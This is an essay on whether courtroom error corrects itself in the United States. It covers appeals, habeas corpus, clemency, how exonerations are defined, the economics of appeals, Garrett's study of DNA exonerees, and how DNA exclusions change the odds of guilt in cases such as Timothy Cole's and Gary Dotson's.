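# Whether courtroom error corrects itself over time: appeals, new science and DNA exonerations

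## What would it mean for courtroom error to correct itself?

Judges and juries in criminal trials use testimony, documents and physical traces to decide whether a person committed a crime, and sometimes they get it wrong. Convicted people can challenge the verdict afterwards, and since 1989 DNA tests on old biological samples have given some of them proof that earlier prisoners could not get. An exoneration officially clears a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), based on a database that three American universities run, lists 3,646 exonerations in the United States from 1989 through 2024. Judges and scholars disagree about whether those cases show that the legal system finds its own mistakes or are only the few mistakes that happened to surface.

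Before DNA testing, many lawyers doubted that courts convicted innocent people. In 1923 Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, wrote that "the ghost of the innocent man convicted" had always haunted American procedure, and called it "an unreal dream". *Judging Innocence*, law professor Brandon Garrett's 2008 study of the first 200 people whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, cites the remark as typical of what people in the criminal courts long believed. DNA tests have since shown that courts do convict innocent people, and the argument now is about how many they convict and what becomes of them.

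### Two readings of the same cases

The best-known argument that the courts correct their own errors comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a state law requiring a death sentence when the considerations for and against it weighed the same. Justice David Souter, dissenting with three colleagues, had pointed to exonerations from death row. Illinois, he noted, had executed 12 people since 1977 and released 13 from death row, some of them after evidence showed their innocence. Scalia answered that the dissenters wrote as though "some outside force" had produced these exonerations. He argued that appeals, habeas corpus (a court's review of whether a prisoner's detention is lawful) and the governor's pardon are all part of the system, so a release by any of them "demonstrates not the failure of the system but its success".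 He added that the dissent could not name one clear case of an innocent person being executed, and he quoted an error rate for felony convictions of a small fraction of one per cent, which critics dispute.

Samuel Gross, the University of Michigan law professor who helped found the Registry, draws the opposite lesson. Gross (2017), in *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know*, calls exonerated people "the fortunate few" and concludes that wrongful convictions outnumber exonerations by orders of magnitude. A wrongful conviction is the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime, including cases where no crime took place. Nobody can identify one when it happens, because a court that did would acquit. Gross and Shaffer (2012), in *Exonerations in the United States, 1989*, the Registry's first report, compare the cases discovered years later to the few early human fossils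 that have been found.

They also argue from the pattern of known cases. Their 873 exonerations included 203 for rape and only 47 for robbery. Mistaken eyewitnesses cause most of the known wrongful convictions for both crimes, and police make several times more arrests for robberies by strangers than for rapes by strangers, so one would expect robbery to produce more wrongful convictions. DNA can identify a rapist but hardly ever helps identify a robber, so the most likely explanation is that most innocent people convicted of robbery have not been exonerated.

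Scalia has a point about who corrects errors, since every exoneration is an official act by a prosecutor, court or governor. But this is true by definition, and would be true even if officials cleared only one innocent prisoner in ten thousand. It also explains little about how a case gets that far. A Detroit court convicted Edward Carter of rape in 1974 and sentenced him to life, although he had been in custody for theft when the crime took place. Some thirty years later he asked for a DNA test, but a search showed that the samples had been destroyed. A police officer involved in the search grew curious, found fingerprints from the scene and sent them to the FBI on his own initiative. They matched a convicted sex offender, and Carter went free in 2010. One can credit the system, which employed the officer and kept the fingerprints, but it is harder to say that it would have done the same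 for another prisoner.

### Which errors are at issue

Courts make two kinds of mistake, which people in this debate often conflate. A factual error is a verdict or judgment that is wrong about what happened, whether or not the court followed the law. A legal error is a breach of the rules, as when a judge lets the jury hear testimony that the constitution bars, and it can occur even when the verdict is factually correct.

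Scalia's concurrence describes a case of what he considered purely legal error. A Nebraska jury convicted Jeremy Sheets of murder largely on the taped confession of an accomplice who had since killed himself in jail. Because Sheets could never cross-examine him, the state's supreme court ruled the tape inadmissible, and without it the prosecution did not try Sheets again. He went free, though the ruling did not address whether he had committed the murder. Scalia complained that lists of the exonerated were full of such people. He cited a prosecutor's figures, according to which courts overturn almost two-thirds of death sentences, "virtually none" of them because the defendant was innocent.

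Those figures are a good reason not to treat every reversal as an exoneration, but they also create a problem for Scalia's own thesis. If reviewing courts overturn so many death sentences but almost never on grounds of innocence, a high reversal rate shows that they enforce the rules but cannot show that they find factual errors. Scalia also counted the release of people "whose guilt has not been established beyond a reasonable doubt" as a success, so his idea of correction is broader than getting the facts right.

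Factual errors can also go in either direction. A court can acquit a person who committed the crime, which is as wrong about the past as a wrongful conviction. Lawyers have traditionally treated wrongful acquittal as the lesser evil, but the public may not agree. The Marshall Project (2023) reports surveys of more than 12,000 people by Garrett and his fellow law professor Gregory Mitchell, in which over 60 per cent of Americans rated the two errors equally bad. The review process still treats them differently, because the stages that follow a guilty verdict exist for the convicted person's benefit, while the constitutional rule against double jeopardy generally stops the state from trying an acquitted person again.

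### From the verdict to the governor's desk

Timothy Cole's case illustrates those stages. In 1985 a man abducted and raped a student at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. Two weeks later police showed the victim six photographs. Five were black-and-white side views, and the other was a colour picture of Cole, a fellow student, facing the camera. She chose Cole. His brother and several friends swore that he had been at home studying, but the court convicted him in 1986 and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

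The earliest remedy is a motion for a new trial, which goes to the judge who presided and who may hear new facts while they are freshest. Cole had no new facts that would have settled the matter, but Rayshard Futrell did. A Detroit court convicted him of murder in November 2009 on the word of a witness who had seen the gunman's face for a few seconds. His appeal lawyer found that police had footage from a shop camera showing Futrell nearby in clothes very different from the killer's. She put it before the trial judge ten months after the trial, before any appeal court had heard argument, and the prosecutor agreed to drop the case. Gross regards this as the quickest and cheapest way to undo a wrongful conviction, but notes that many states have no regular procedure for such hearings and that some judges disapprove of them where they exist.

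The direct appeal comes next and is the first review by a higher court. The appeal judges normally work from the trial record and take no new evidence. They ask whether the trial was conducted properly, and a defendant who wins usually gets another trial rather than a declaration of innocence. Cole lost his appeal. The judges seem to have had few grounds for overturning the verdict, since a sincere witness had identified him in open court and it was the jury's job to decide whether to believe her. Most convicted people do not get this far, because about 95 per cent of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and a defendant who pleads guilty generally gives up the right to appeal.

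After that, a prisoner can seek post-conviction review through proceedings such as habeas corpus, which can in principle consider facts from outside the trial record. Judges still decide, in state court and sometimes afterwards in federal court. The prisoner has to find the new facts, usually from a cell and without a lawyer, because the state has no general duty to appoint one at this stage. Gross and Shaffer describe courts and prosecutors as "exceedingly reluctant" to reopen a case so late. In 1995 a Texas prisoner named Jerry Wayne Johnson wrote to the Lubbock police and prosecutors to say that he had committed the rape for which Cole was convicted. They ignored him. Cole died in prison in 1999. Johnson wrote again in 2000, this time to a judge, who summarily rejected the letter. DNA tests that the Innocence Project of Texas obtained in 2008 proved Johnson right, and a court cleared Cole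 in 2009. Nearly all exonerations, like Cole's, happen after the ordinary appeals are over.

The last resort is clemency, the power of a governor, or in some states a board, to pardon. Rules of evidence don't limit what a governor may consider, but a governor doesn't have to act. Scalia gave this stage a good deal of weight in *Herrera v. Collins*, a 1993 case about a condemned man's claim of innocence, where he thought it improbable that truly convincing evidence would "fail to produce an executive pardon". Admirand and Cohen (2013) reply that governors have failed to step in on a number of occasions. Pardons also often come after a court has already corrected the error, as Cole's did in 2010. Of the 873 people in the Registry's first report, 113 received a pardon, but courts had already dismissed the charges against 41 of them and acquitted another three at a retrial. This is partly because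 an exonerated person in Texas may need a pardon to claim compensation.

In 673 of the 873 cases, a court dismissed the charges after new evidence emerged, generally because the prosecution asked it to. Juries or judges acquitted 76 people at a second trial. The prosecutor, whose office won the conviction, is thus very often the official whose change of mind matters most.

### What counts as an exoneration

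No statute defines "exoneration". NYU Law (2026) describes a court ruling, *Brown*, that criticised a district attorney's office for giving a "false impression" by speaking of exonerations when the people it helped were not always innocent. Researchers usually use the definition in the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*. It requires that a person was convicted and later freed from every legal consequence of the conviction after the evidence was re-examined. This can happen through an official declaration of innocence. It can also happen through a full pardon, or an acquittal or dismissal of all related charges, if evidence of innocence that was not presented at trial had emerged by then. After a guilty plea, the evidence must have been unknown to both the defendant and the court at the time of the plea. The official responsible need not cite the new evidence as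 the reason for the decision.

The definition therefore depends on what officials did, so it can include guilty people and leave out innocent ones. Timothy Hennis, convicted of a triple murder in North Carolina in 1986, won an acquittal at his retrial in 1989 and appeared on an early list of exonerations. In 2010 a military court convicted him of the same killings, and the researchers removed him from the list. Gross and Shaffer accept that a small number of other guilty people must remain among their cases, but say they do not know which.

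The opposite mistake is easier to document. An Iowa court convicted Curtis McGhee and Terry Harrington of the same murder in 1978, based on the testimony of a supposed accomplice. In 2003 the state's supreme court threw out both convictions because police had concealed evidence about another suspect. By then the key witnesses had all recanted. Prosecutors offered each man a deal. McGhee pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and was released, while Harrington refused and won a dismissal. Harrington counts as exonerated and McGhee does not, though the evidence against both had been discredited at the same time. Gross and Shaffer excluded from their list at least 44 defendants who might have been exonerated had they not taken similar deals. They also excluded at least 16 others, very probably innocent, whose convictions were overturned because the original evidence was too weak, without any new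 evidence.

Official exoneration can also come decades after a wrongful conviction. In 2012 Gross and Shaffer gave Kerry Max Cook as a famous example of a man who was almost certainly innocent but had not been exonerated. Texas had twice sentenced him to death for a 1977 murder, and he had taken a plea deal in 1999 to get out of prison, two months before DNA pointed to another man. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in June 2024, 46 years after his first conviction. Until then, a count of exonerations would not have included his case.

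### Three quantities

Whether courtroom error corrects itself depends on how much of it officials ever find, how long they take, and whether the share found keeps growing. Let F(t) be the fraction of a single year's wrongful convictions that end in exoneration within t years.

F eventually levels off at the share of wrongful convictions that are ever found. Researchers can count exonerations, with gaps, but they cannot count wrongful convictions, the denominator of that share. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *Exoneration registry tracks 10 years of data* (2022), Gross guessed that perhaps one or two innocent defendants in a hundred are ever exonerated.

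We can measure how long correction takes only for errors that somebody found. People exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, according to the National Registry of Exonerations, and in death penalty cases the average gap between conviction and exoneration is about 15 years. These averages leave out wrongly convicted prisoners who die before anyone clears them, so we can't use them to work out how long a typical wrongful conviction lasts.

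The hardest thing to establish is whether F keeps rising. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the errors still hidden came to light each year, indefinitely. Then F(t) = 1 − 0.98^t, or about 45 per cent after thirty years and 87 per cent after a century, and nearly every error would eventually surface. That would be full self-correction, although much of it would come too late for the person concerned. But the yearly chance of discovery may shrink as laboratories discard samples, witnesses die and prisoners finish their sentences. If it shrinks fast enough, F levels off and the remaining errors stay hidden. Gross describes one such drop, which happens when a court reduces a death sentence to life imprisonment. The lawyers and money that surround capital cases move elsewhere, and an innocent prisoner's prospects fall back towards those of anyone else convicted of murder.

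Annual exoneration totals cannot show whether courtroom error corrects itself. Known exonerations rose from fewer than 30 in 1989 to more than 150 in 2015, but the convictions on the Registry's list date back as far as 1956, and far more people and money now go into re-examining old cases than in 1989. The yearly count could rise for decades while the great majority of any one year's wrongful convictions remained undiscovered.

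## Do appeals catch mistakes of fact?

Almost everyone convicted at trial can appeal, and experienced judges usually decide the appeal within a few years. If appeals caught most factual errors, a typical wrongful conviction would soon be overturned, and innocent prisoners would seldom need habeas corpus, DNA tests or pardons.

### The economic case for appeals

Legal economists have a well-known argument that appeals should correct errors at low cost. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) asks why a society should pay for a second court when it could spend the money on making trials more accurate. He answers that the losing party often knows whether the court got the case wrong, while the state does not. Making trials more accurate adds to the cost of every case, but an appeal costs money only when somebody brings one. If most of the people who appeal are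 victims of error, the higher court spends most of its time on cases that were wrongly decided.

The argument depends on the losing party's incentives, which Shavell set out in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"* (1996). A losing party can expect to gain Rc from an appeal if the trial court made an error, and Rn if it did not. Rc is larger than Rn because appeal judges are more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones. If the cost of appealing is between Rn and Rc, losing parties appeal only when the court made an error. Suppose that winning is worth $100,000, and that appeal judges reverse 60 per cent of wrong decisions and 10 per cent of right ones. Then Rc is $60,000 and Rn is $10,000, so a cost between those figures deters only appeals against right decisions. If appealing costs less than Rn, every losing party will appeal, but the state can charge a fee to bring the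 cost into that range. If it costs more than Rc, nobody will appeal, and the state can offer a subsidy.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that rational judges would upset this arrangement. If they knew that only wronged parties appealed, they would reverse every time, and then everybody would appeal. Shavell replied that judges do not treat the bringing of an appeal as evidence, and that civil procedure teachers he had asked thought doing so would be unseemly. He seems to be right about criminal appeals, at least, since judges uphold the great majority of convictions.

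Appeals might also make trial courts less careful. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, point out that a judge who dreads the embarrassment of a reversal will take more care, but one who mainly wants the final outcome to be right may take less, because the appeal court will fix some of the mistakes. In their model, a judge who makes a mistake suffers a loss of αh if there is no appeal, where h is the harm to society and α is how much the judge minds it. With appeals, the expected loss becomes (1 − q)αh + qz, where q is the chance that the appeal court corrects the mistake and z is the pain of being reversed. If z is smaller than αh, appeals reduce the judge's expected loss from a mistake.

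Appeals could increase the final error rate if trial courts come to rely on them. Suppose that appeals correct 30 per cent of errors, but that this reliance raises the trial courts' error rate from 10 to 15 per cent. The final error rate is then 10.5 per cent, slightly higher than the 10 per cent without appeals. This is only a theoretical possibility, and much depends on what motivates judges and jurors.

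### When the losing party is a prisoner

Innocent prisoners generally know that the verdict is false, as Shavell's argument requires, but this is not the kind of knowledge that wins appeals. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) describes the litigant's information as being about "legal error", which is mostly what appeal judges look for. Someone who was at home on the night of a murder knows that the eyewitness is mistaken, but may not know whether the police steered that witness towards a particular photograph.

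The cost of appealing does little to separate innocent prisoners from guilty ones. Anyone facing decades in prison stands to gain a lot from even a small chance of reversal, and the state must provide a lawyer for the first appeal if the defendant cannot afford one. Guilty people therefore appeal too, because their expected gain is well above the cost. A fee high enough to deter a guilty prisoner serving life would also shut out innocent prisoners with no money, and Shavell sees substantial obstacles to using fees.

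DNA test results give some idea of how readily guilty people seek review, even when the test is likely to count against them. Garrett cites a 2006 estimate that about 60 per cent of the tests requested by the Innocence Project, a New York organisation that represents prisoners, pointed to the client's guilt.

The remaining assumption is that appeal judges can recognise a wrong verdict better than the trial court could. Chopard and colleagues argue that they can because appeal courts sit in larger panels and may have more experienced judges, and they say these courts reconsider cases in full. That is a fair description of France, where since 2001 defendants and prosecutors have been able to appeal verdicts in the most serious criminal cases and have a second court hear the case again. American appeal judges do not rehear the witnesses. If they are no more likely to reverse a wrongful conviction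 than a sound one, Rc equals Rn for prisoners facing the same sentence, and no fee or subsidy can make appeals separate the innocent from the guilty.

### How appeal judges treat the facts

On questions of fact, American appeals judges defer to the jurors, who watched the witnesses testify. In a transcript, a sincere but mistaken witness looks much like an accurate one.

A convicted person can still argue that the evidence was too weak. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), judges who hear this claim must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt, not whether they would have convicted themselves. A victim's identification of the defendant in court is normally enough, because a rational juror could believe it even over alibi witnesses like Timothy Cole's. The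 test helps judges throw out a case when the prosecution lacks evidence on an element, but it is much less useful when the prosecution has evidence on every element and some of it is false.

If the judges find an error at the trial, they must decide whether it affected the outcome. If they conclude that it did not, they call it harmless error and let the conviction stand. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Chapman v. California*, the prosecution must show beyond reasonable doubt that a constitutional error did not contribute to the verdict. In some other claims, the burden is on the prisoner. Someone who complains of an incompetent lawyer, for instance, must show a reasonable probability that a competent one would have changed the result.

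The Supreme Court has told judges to ask how an error at trial affected the jury's actual verdict, not whether the other evidence would have justified a conviction. In practice, judges often weigh the other evidence, which is a particular problem for innocent people. If that evidence includes testimony from a mistaken witness, the judges will count it as proof of guilt and may conclude that the other errors did no harm.

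At Larry Holdren's trial, the state's expert testified about hairs from the crime. DNA tests later contradicted that testimony. In 1994 a federal appeals court acknowledged the conflict but called it "at most harmless error". Further proceedings eventually cleared him.

### What happened to 200 innocent people

Garrett studied how these rules worked for innocent defendants, using the cases of 200 people whom DNA tests cleared between 1989 and April 2007. Nearly all had been in prison for rape, murder or both, and only nine had pleaded guilty. He found written court decisions for 133 of them and recorded every claim they had made and every ruling, from direct appeal to federal habeas corpus. He then counted how many had won a reversal before DNA cleared them, including only orders that threw out the conviction and survived any further appeal.

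Courts reversed 18 of the 133 convictions, or 14 per cent. Thirteen of the reversals came on direct appeal, one in state post-conviction review and four in federal habeas proceedings. Courts reversed seven of the 12 capital convictions but only 11 of the other 121, or 9 per cent, so the capital cases raised the overall rate.

To find out whether 9 per cent was high or low, Garrett matched each of the 121 noncapital cases with one that had no DNA test but came from the same state, was decided in the same year and involved convictions for the same crimes. Courts had reversed 12 of the matched cases, or 10 per cent. So innocent people did no better on appeal than other people with similar convictions. In Shavell's terms, Rc and Rn look about the same.

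The next table shows how the 133 fared when they challenged the evidence against them. Many had been convicted on more than one kind of evidence.

| Evidence used at trial | People convicted partly on it | Challenged it in any way | Won a reversal on that challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness identification | 104 | 47 | 4 |
| Forensic evidence | 77 | 25 | 6 |
| Informant testimony | 30 | 12 | 1 |
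| Confession | 20 | 13 | 0 |

Twenty-nine people argued that the police had used a suggestive identification procedure, such as hinting at which person in a line-up was the suspect, but none won on this ground. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Manson v. Brathwaite*, a judge can admit even a suggestive identification if it seems reliable for other reasons, such as the witness's certainty. Psychologists have long objected that suggestion can itself make a witness certain. The four successful challenges relied on less direct arguments. One man won because the trial judge had not warned the jury that people are worse at identifying strangers of another race.

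Confessions were no easier to challenge. Ten people argued that the police had coerced them or had failed to give the required warnings, and all ten lost. Courts ask whether a confession was voluntary, and a prisoner who cannot prove coercion has no separate constitutional claim that it was false. Earl Washington, a Virginia man with an intellectual disability, confessed to a murder he had not committed and was sentenced to death. In 1993 a federal appeals court stressed that he had supplied details of the crime "without prompting". DNA evidence later showed that he was innocent and so could not have known those details first-hand, and in 2006 a federal jury found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession. Ron Williamson, who had also confessed, won a new trial because his lawyer had neglected both his mental illness and another man's confession. The table follows Garrett's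 count, which does not treat that reversal as a successful confession challenge.

Nobody in the study claimed on appeal that the state had knowingly fabricated forensic evidence, though some had grounds to. Six won on forensic points, mainly through rules of evidence or complaints about their lawyers. Few defendants had been able to pay for their own expert, and 45 of the 133 never challenged any of the four kinds of evidence. Garrett explained that "factual claims require expensive investigation" and that the legal standards make success rare in any case (University of Virginia, 2007).

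Judges were often confident that these innocent people were guilty. Garrett found that in half of the 133 cases a court referred to the person's guilt, typically by describing how reliable the prosecution's evidence was. Judges called that evidence "overwhelming" in 13 of the innocent people's cases (10 per cent) and in 8 per cent of the comparison cases, so the word was of very little use in identifying who was innocent. Courts ruled that errors were harmless in 43 of the 133 cases, and in 21 of those a court had agreed that the underlying complaint was valid.

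In 1984 a Chicago court convicted Ronnie Bullock, one of the 13, of raping a nine-year-old girl. The girl had picked him out of a line-up, as had a 12-year-old who had been attacked in the same neighbourhood. An Illinois appeal court upheld the conviction in 1987. DNA tests on the younger girl's clothing cleared him in 1994.

Appeal judges noticed some weak cases. Eleven of the 18 reversals rested on problems with the prosecution's evidence, and in four others the jury had not heard evidence that somebody else was guilty. Nineteen people lost their appeals even though at least one dissenting judge would have granted relief and remarked on how weak the case was.

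Most of the 18 defendants who won reversals were not freed by them. Prosecutors retried 12, and juries convicted all 12 again. The other six had DNA results before their retrials could begin. Ronald Cotton, one of the 12, won a new trial in 1987, when North Carolina's supreme court ruled that the jury should have heard evidence pointing to another man. A second jury found him guilty, and he remained in prison until DNA cleared him.

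### The people an appeal freed early

Garrett could study only people who still needed a DNA test. An innocent prisoner who wins an appeal has no reason to seek a test if a second jury acquits or the prosecutor drops the case, so the case never enters the sample. This at least partly explains why all 12 retrials ended in conviction.

Studying only people who are still convicted could greatly understate how often innocent people win reversals. Suppose that 1,000 innocent people appeal and judges reverse 300 of the convictions. Prosecutors drop the charges or lose at retrial in 240 of those cases, and win again in 60. Someone who later studied the 760 people still convicted would find that only 60, about 8 per cent, had ever won a reversal, although the true rate was 30 per cent.

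The comparison group has no such filter, so it includes people whose reversal ended the case for good. The 9 per cent figure for innocent people therefore omits the most successful appeals, while the 10 per cent figure for everyone else includes them. This seriously weakens the comparison, and appeals probably do more for innocent people than the two percentages suggest. Garrett acknowledges that he cannot tell how many innocent people won without DNA. The National Registry of Exonerations cannot provide that number either, because it counts a reversal followed by dismissal only if new evidence of innocence emerged.

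Still, appeals seem unlikely to free most innocent people. To do so, judges would have to reverse wrongful convictions at more than five times the comparison group's rate, using tests that mostly don't require them to decide whether the defendant committed the crime. The comparison group, which includes people who won early, also gives some evidence that factual claims are hard to win. Twelve people in it complained of suggestive identification procedures, and one won.

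Some of the comparison group may have been innocent too, which would make the two reversal rates look more alike than they should. For example, Bullock's match was Daniel Holland, whom an Illinois court convicted of rape in 1981. The evidence included confessions he gave on a day when he suffered two fractured ribs and had what the trial judge called a "very severe physical confrontation" with police. A federal judge granted him relief in 1990, but an appeals court reversed the decision. He asked for a DNA test in 1996, was refused, and apparently died in prison in 2005, so nobody knows whether he was guilty.

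A few innocent people in the comparison group would not change the result much. Even if one in twenty were innocent, or about six people, and two of them had won reversals, the reversal rate for the other 115 would be just under 9 per cent. The small size of the groups matters more. With 121 cases in each, the margin of error on the difference between their reversal rates is roughly seven percentage points either way, so judges could have been noticeably better at helping the innocent than the guilty without a detectable difference in the results.

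### Current rates and the effect of guilty pleas

Appeals in rape and murder cases succeed more often than most. Federal appeals courts decided 7,547 criminal appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts. The Fifth Circuit, one of the busiest of these courts, covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It reversed 3.5 per cent of criminal cases and 1.6 per cent of petitions by federal prisoners, according to clerk's figures in BAFFC's *The Life of an Appeal in the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals* (2025). It reversed 22 per cent of its other civil cases involving the federal government. State figures are patchier, but *Affirmed*, an older study of a California appeal court, put reversals of convictions at about 5 per cent of criminal appeals.

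These rates include reversals for purely legal errors, and many federal criminal appeals dispute only the sentence, so the share of appeals that correct a factual error must be lower. Still, a low reversal rate alone does not prove that judges miss most wrongful convictions. If 3 per cent of the people who appealed were innocent, a court that reversed 3.5 per cent of convictions could in principle free them all. But judges reverse convictions mainly on grounds other than innocence.

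Federal habeas corpus succeeds even less often. Garrett cites studies by the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, which found that about 1 per cent of petitions succeeded in the early 1990s. After Congress imposed stricter rules and deadlines in 1996, the rate fell to 0.35 per cent, or one petition in 284. The innocent people in his own study did far better, as four of the 30 who sought federal habeas won. This is some evidence that federal judges could recognise a bad case. But the sample is small, one of the four winners had been sentenced to death, and nearly all of the 30 filed before the 1996 law took effect.

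Misdemeanours, the less serious offences, outnumber felonies by more than three to one, but King and Heise (2019) estimate in *Misdemeanor Appeals* that appeal courts review no more than eight in every ten thousand. Among felonies, the main obstacle is the guilty plea, which usually leaves the defendant with, at most, the right to contest the sentence or the validity of the plea. Without a trial, appeal judges have no testimony to examine and no jury verdict to test for sufficient evidence. An innocent person who pleads guilty knows that the conviction is wrong, as Shavell's argument assumes, but has given up the chance to appeal on that ground.

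Only about 50 of every 1,000 felony convictions follow a trial. If all 50 defendants appealed and 10 per cent won, as in the comparison group, courts would reverse five convictions. The 950 convictions without a trial would get little or no review of the facts.

The DNA cases provide little evidence about those 950. Only nine of the 200 people in Garrett's study had pleaded guilty, although pleas accounted for 68 per cent of murder convictions and 84 per cent of rape convictions nationally. Garrett suggests that some had refused to plead guilty because they knew they were innocent, or had not been offered a deal they could accept. Still, some innocent people plead guilty to very serious crimes. John Dixon pleaded guilty to rape and kidnapping in 1991 after the victim identified him, and was sentenced to 45 years. He later said the plea had not been voluntary and asked for a DNA test, which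 led to his release in 2001.

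## When can a DNA test show that a verdict was wrong?

DNA tests could identify the innocent prisoners in Garrett's study because someone had kept biological material from the crime, which an analyst could compare with the prisoner's DNA. Appeal judges working from transcripts could not tell these prisoners from other people convicted of the same crimes.

### From a stain to a profile

Nearly every human cell contains a full copy of a person's DNA, so samples can come from blood, semen, saliva, hair, bone or skin cells left by a touch. DNA can last for years in proper storage (Kothari, 2026, *Five Facts About DNA Testing and Wrongful Convictions in 2026*). A technician cuts a piece from the stain, breaks the cells open and purifies the DNA. In rape cases, an extra step separates sperm from the victim's cells. The laboratory then copies selected stretches of DNA many times using the polymerase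 chain reaction (PCR) and measures them. Standard American tests now cover at least 20 places where a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone has two repeat counts at each place, one from each parent, and the list of these counts is the profile.

If the prisoner's profile matches the stain, the analyst still has to work out how many other people would match by chance. A mismatch doesn't require that calculation. If the stain shows 12 and 15 repeats at one place in the DNA and the prisoner has 9 and 11, he did not leave it, provided that the reading is clear and nobody mixed up the samples. This result is called an exclusion.

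A second laboratory can repeat a DNA test, but nobody else can inspect the memory that an eyewitness compares with a face in a line-up, and police can change that memory by suggestion. Witnesses who agree can still all be wrong. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*, which covers 375 people cleared by 2020, found mistaken identifications in 69 per cent of cases. In about a third of those, different witnesses had picked the same innocent person.

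### Gary Dotson's two tests

In July 1977 Cathleen Crowell, aged 16, told police near Chicago that three young men had pulled up in a car and one of them had raped her. She identified Gary Dotson from a photograph and then in a line-up. She had described a clean-shaven man, but Dotson had a full moustache when police arrested him five days after the supposed attack. A jury convicted him in 1979, and the judge sentenced him to 25 to 50 years.

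The forensic evidence at the trial was a blood-group test. According to Northwestern Law's *First DNA Exoneration*, a state scientist testified that the semen on Crowell's underwear came from a man with type B blood who secreted its markers into his other body fluids. Dotson fit this description, as did about 10 per cent of white men. But Crowell had the same blood type and was also a secretor, so the markers could have come from her, and about two-thirds of men could have left the semen. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. By the scientist's testimony, the result was ten times more probable if Dotson was the source than if a random man was, but the correct ratio was about one and a half.

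In 1985 Crowell said that she had made up the rape because she feared that her boyfriend had made her pregnant. The trial judge heard her recant but believed her original testimony. Edward Blake, a forensic scientist working for the defence, had found physical evidence that supported her new account. The sperm on the hospital swab were too sparse, compared with those in the stain, for sex to have taken place when she originally said. Governor James Thompson held his own hearing without calling Blake and concluded that Dotson was guilty. He still cut the sentence to time served, but Dotson later went back to prison for breaking parole.

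Dotson's next lawyer read a magazine article about DNA testing and asked for a test. Alec Jeffreys, the British geneticist who had invented the technique, tried first, but his method needed long, intact strands of DNA. After more than ten years, the DNA had broken down too far to give a result. In April 1988 Thompson announced that the evidence was "simply too stale".

Blake then tried PCR, which needs only short fragments. His version sorted people into 21 types, the most common of which included one person in seven, so a match would have been fairly weak evidence against Dotson, but the test could still exclude him. In August 1988 Blake reported that the semen could not have come from Dotson and could have come from Crowell's boyfriend. The prosecutor had told the jury that Crowell was a virgin, which would have meant that the semen could only have come from the rapist.

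Even then, Dotson waited another year to be cleared. The state's review board had still not acted after nine months, and a court overturned his conviction on 14 August 1989 only after a new petition. Garrett and Northwestern Law count Dotson as the first person in the United States exonerated by DNA, although Gross and Shaffer include David Vasquez among DNA exonerations, and he was cleared of murder in Virginia in January 1989.

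### What an exclusion does to the odds

Suppose that the evidence before a test puts the odds of guilt at 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. An innocent man would always be excluded, and a guilty one would be excluded 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a laboratory mix-up or because the semen came from someone else. To update the odds, we multiply them by the probability of an exclusion if he is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent:

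19 × (0.01 ÷ 1) = 0.19

Odds of 0.19 to 1 mean a 16 per cent chance of guilt. The exclusion outweighs a good eyewitness because it is 100 times as probable if the man is innocent as if he is guilty. If the other evidence was evenly balanced, the original odds of 19 to 1 mean the witness was 19 times as likely to pick him if he was guilty as if he was innocent.

Now suppose that the sample is a hair from a shop floor, or semen recovered from a victim who also had a partner, and that a guilty man would be excluded 30 per cent of the time. The odds of guilt fall only to 19 × 0.3 = 5.7 to 1, or an 85 per cent chance that he is guilty. The laboratory work may be as good as in the first case, but we are less sure that the culprit left the sample, and testing often can't settle that. With these starting odds, an excluded man is still more likely guilty than not if the chance of excluding a guilty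 man is above about 5 per cent.

At 85 per cent there is considerable doubt, and many jurors would presumably acquit. But prosecutors who have other evidence can win by arguing that the sample has nothing to do with the crime. Scientific American's *Genetic Genealogy Can Stop Violent Criminals and Free the Wrongly Convicted* describes how they did so against Robert and David Bintz, brothers charged with the 1987 murder of Sandra Lison, a bartender in Green Bay, Wisconsin. Semen on Lison's body matched a spot of blood on her dress, and DNA from both excluded the brothers. A cellmate claimed that David had talked about the killing in his sleep, and under interrogation David confirmed the statements but denied any part in the crime. Prosecutors said that the semen and blood were unrelated to the murder, and the brothers received life sentences.

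Confessions make this argument much easier to win. Of 104 people on the Innocence Project's list whose cases involved false confessions, 23 already had DNA evidence in their favour at trial. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has found more than 100 DNA exonerations involving false confessions, nearly all of which contained details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known. A jury that hears such a confession may start with odds of guilt of 99 to 1 rather than 19 to 1. If it also accepts that a DNA test would exclude a guilty man 30 per cent of the time, it would still put the probability of guilt at about 97 per cent after the exclusion.

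### Which convictions a test can reach

For a DNA test to clear someone, the dispute has to be about who committed the crime. The culprit must also have left biological material that somebody kept and that still yields a profile. A test showing the semen is his doesn't help a man who says the woman consented. DNA also does little to help someone accused of a crime that never happened, unless the prosecution relied on biological evidence, as it did in Dotson's case.

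Gross and Shaffer's figures for exonerations up to February 2012 show how much this varies between crimes.

| Crime | Exonerations | Share involving DNA evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault of an adult | 203 | 84% |
| Homicide | 416 | 30% |
| Child sexual abuse | 102 | 23% |
| Other violent crimes | 94 | 10% |
| Drug and property crimes | 58 | 0% |

Even the homicide figure depends heavily on rape, since three-quarters of the DNA homicide cases involved it. On death row, where prisoners get more legal help than most, DNA played a part in 34 of 200 exonerations, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Limitations of DNA Evidence in Innocence Cases*.

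These are shares of known errors, so they don't measure how many serious crimes leave a useful sample. Kothari says fewer than one in ten of all crimes have DNA evidence, but gives no source.

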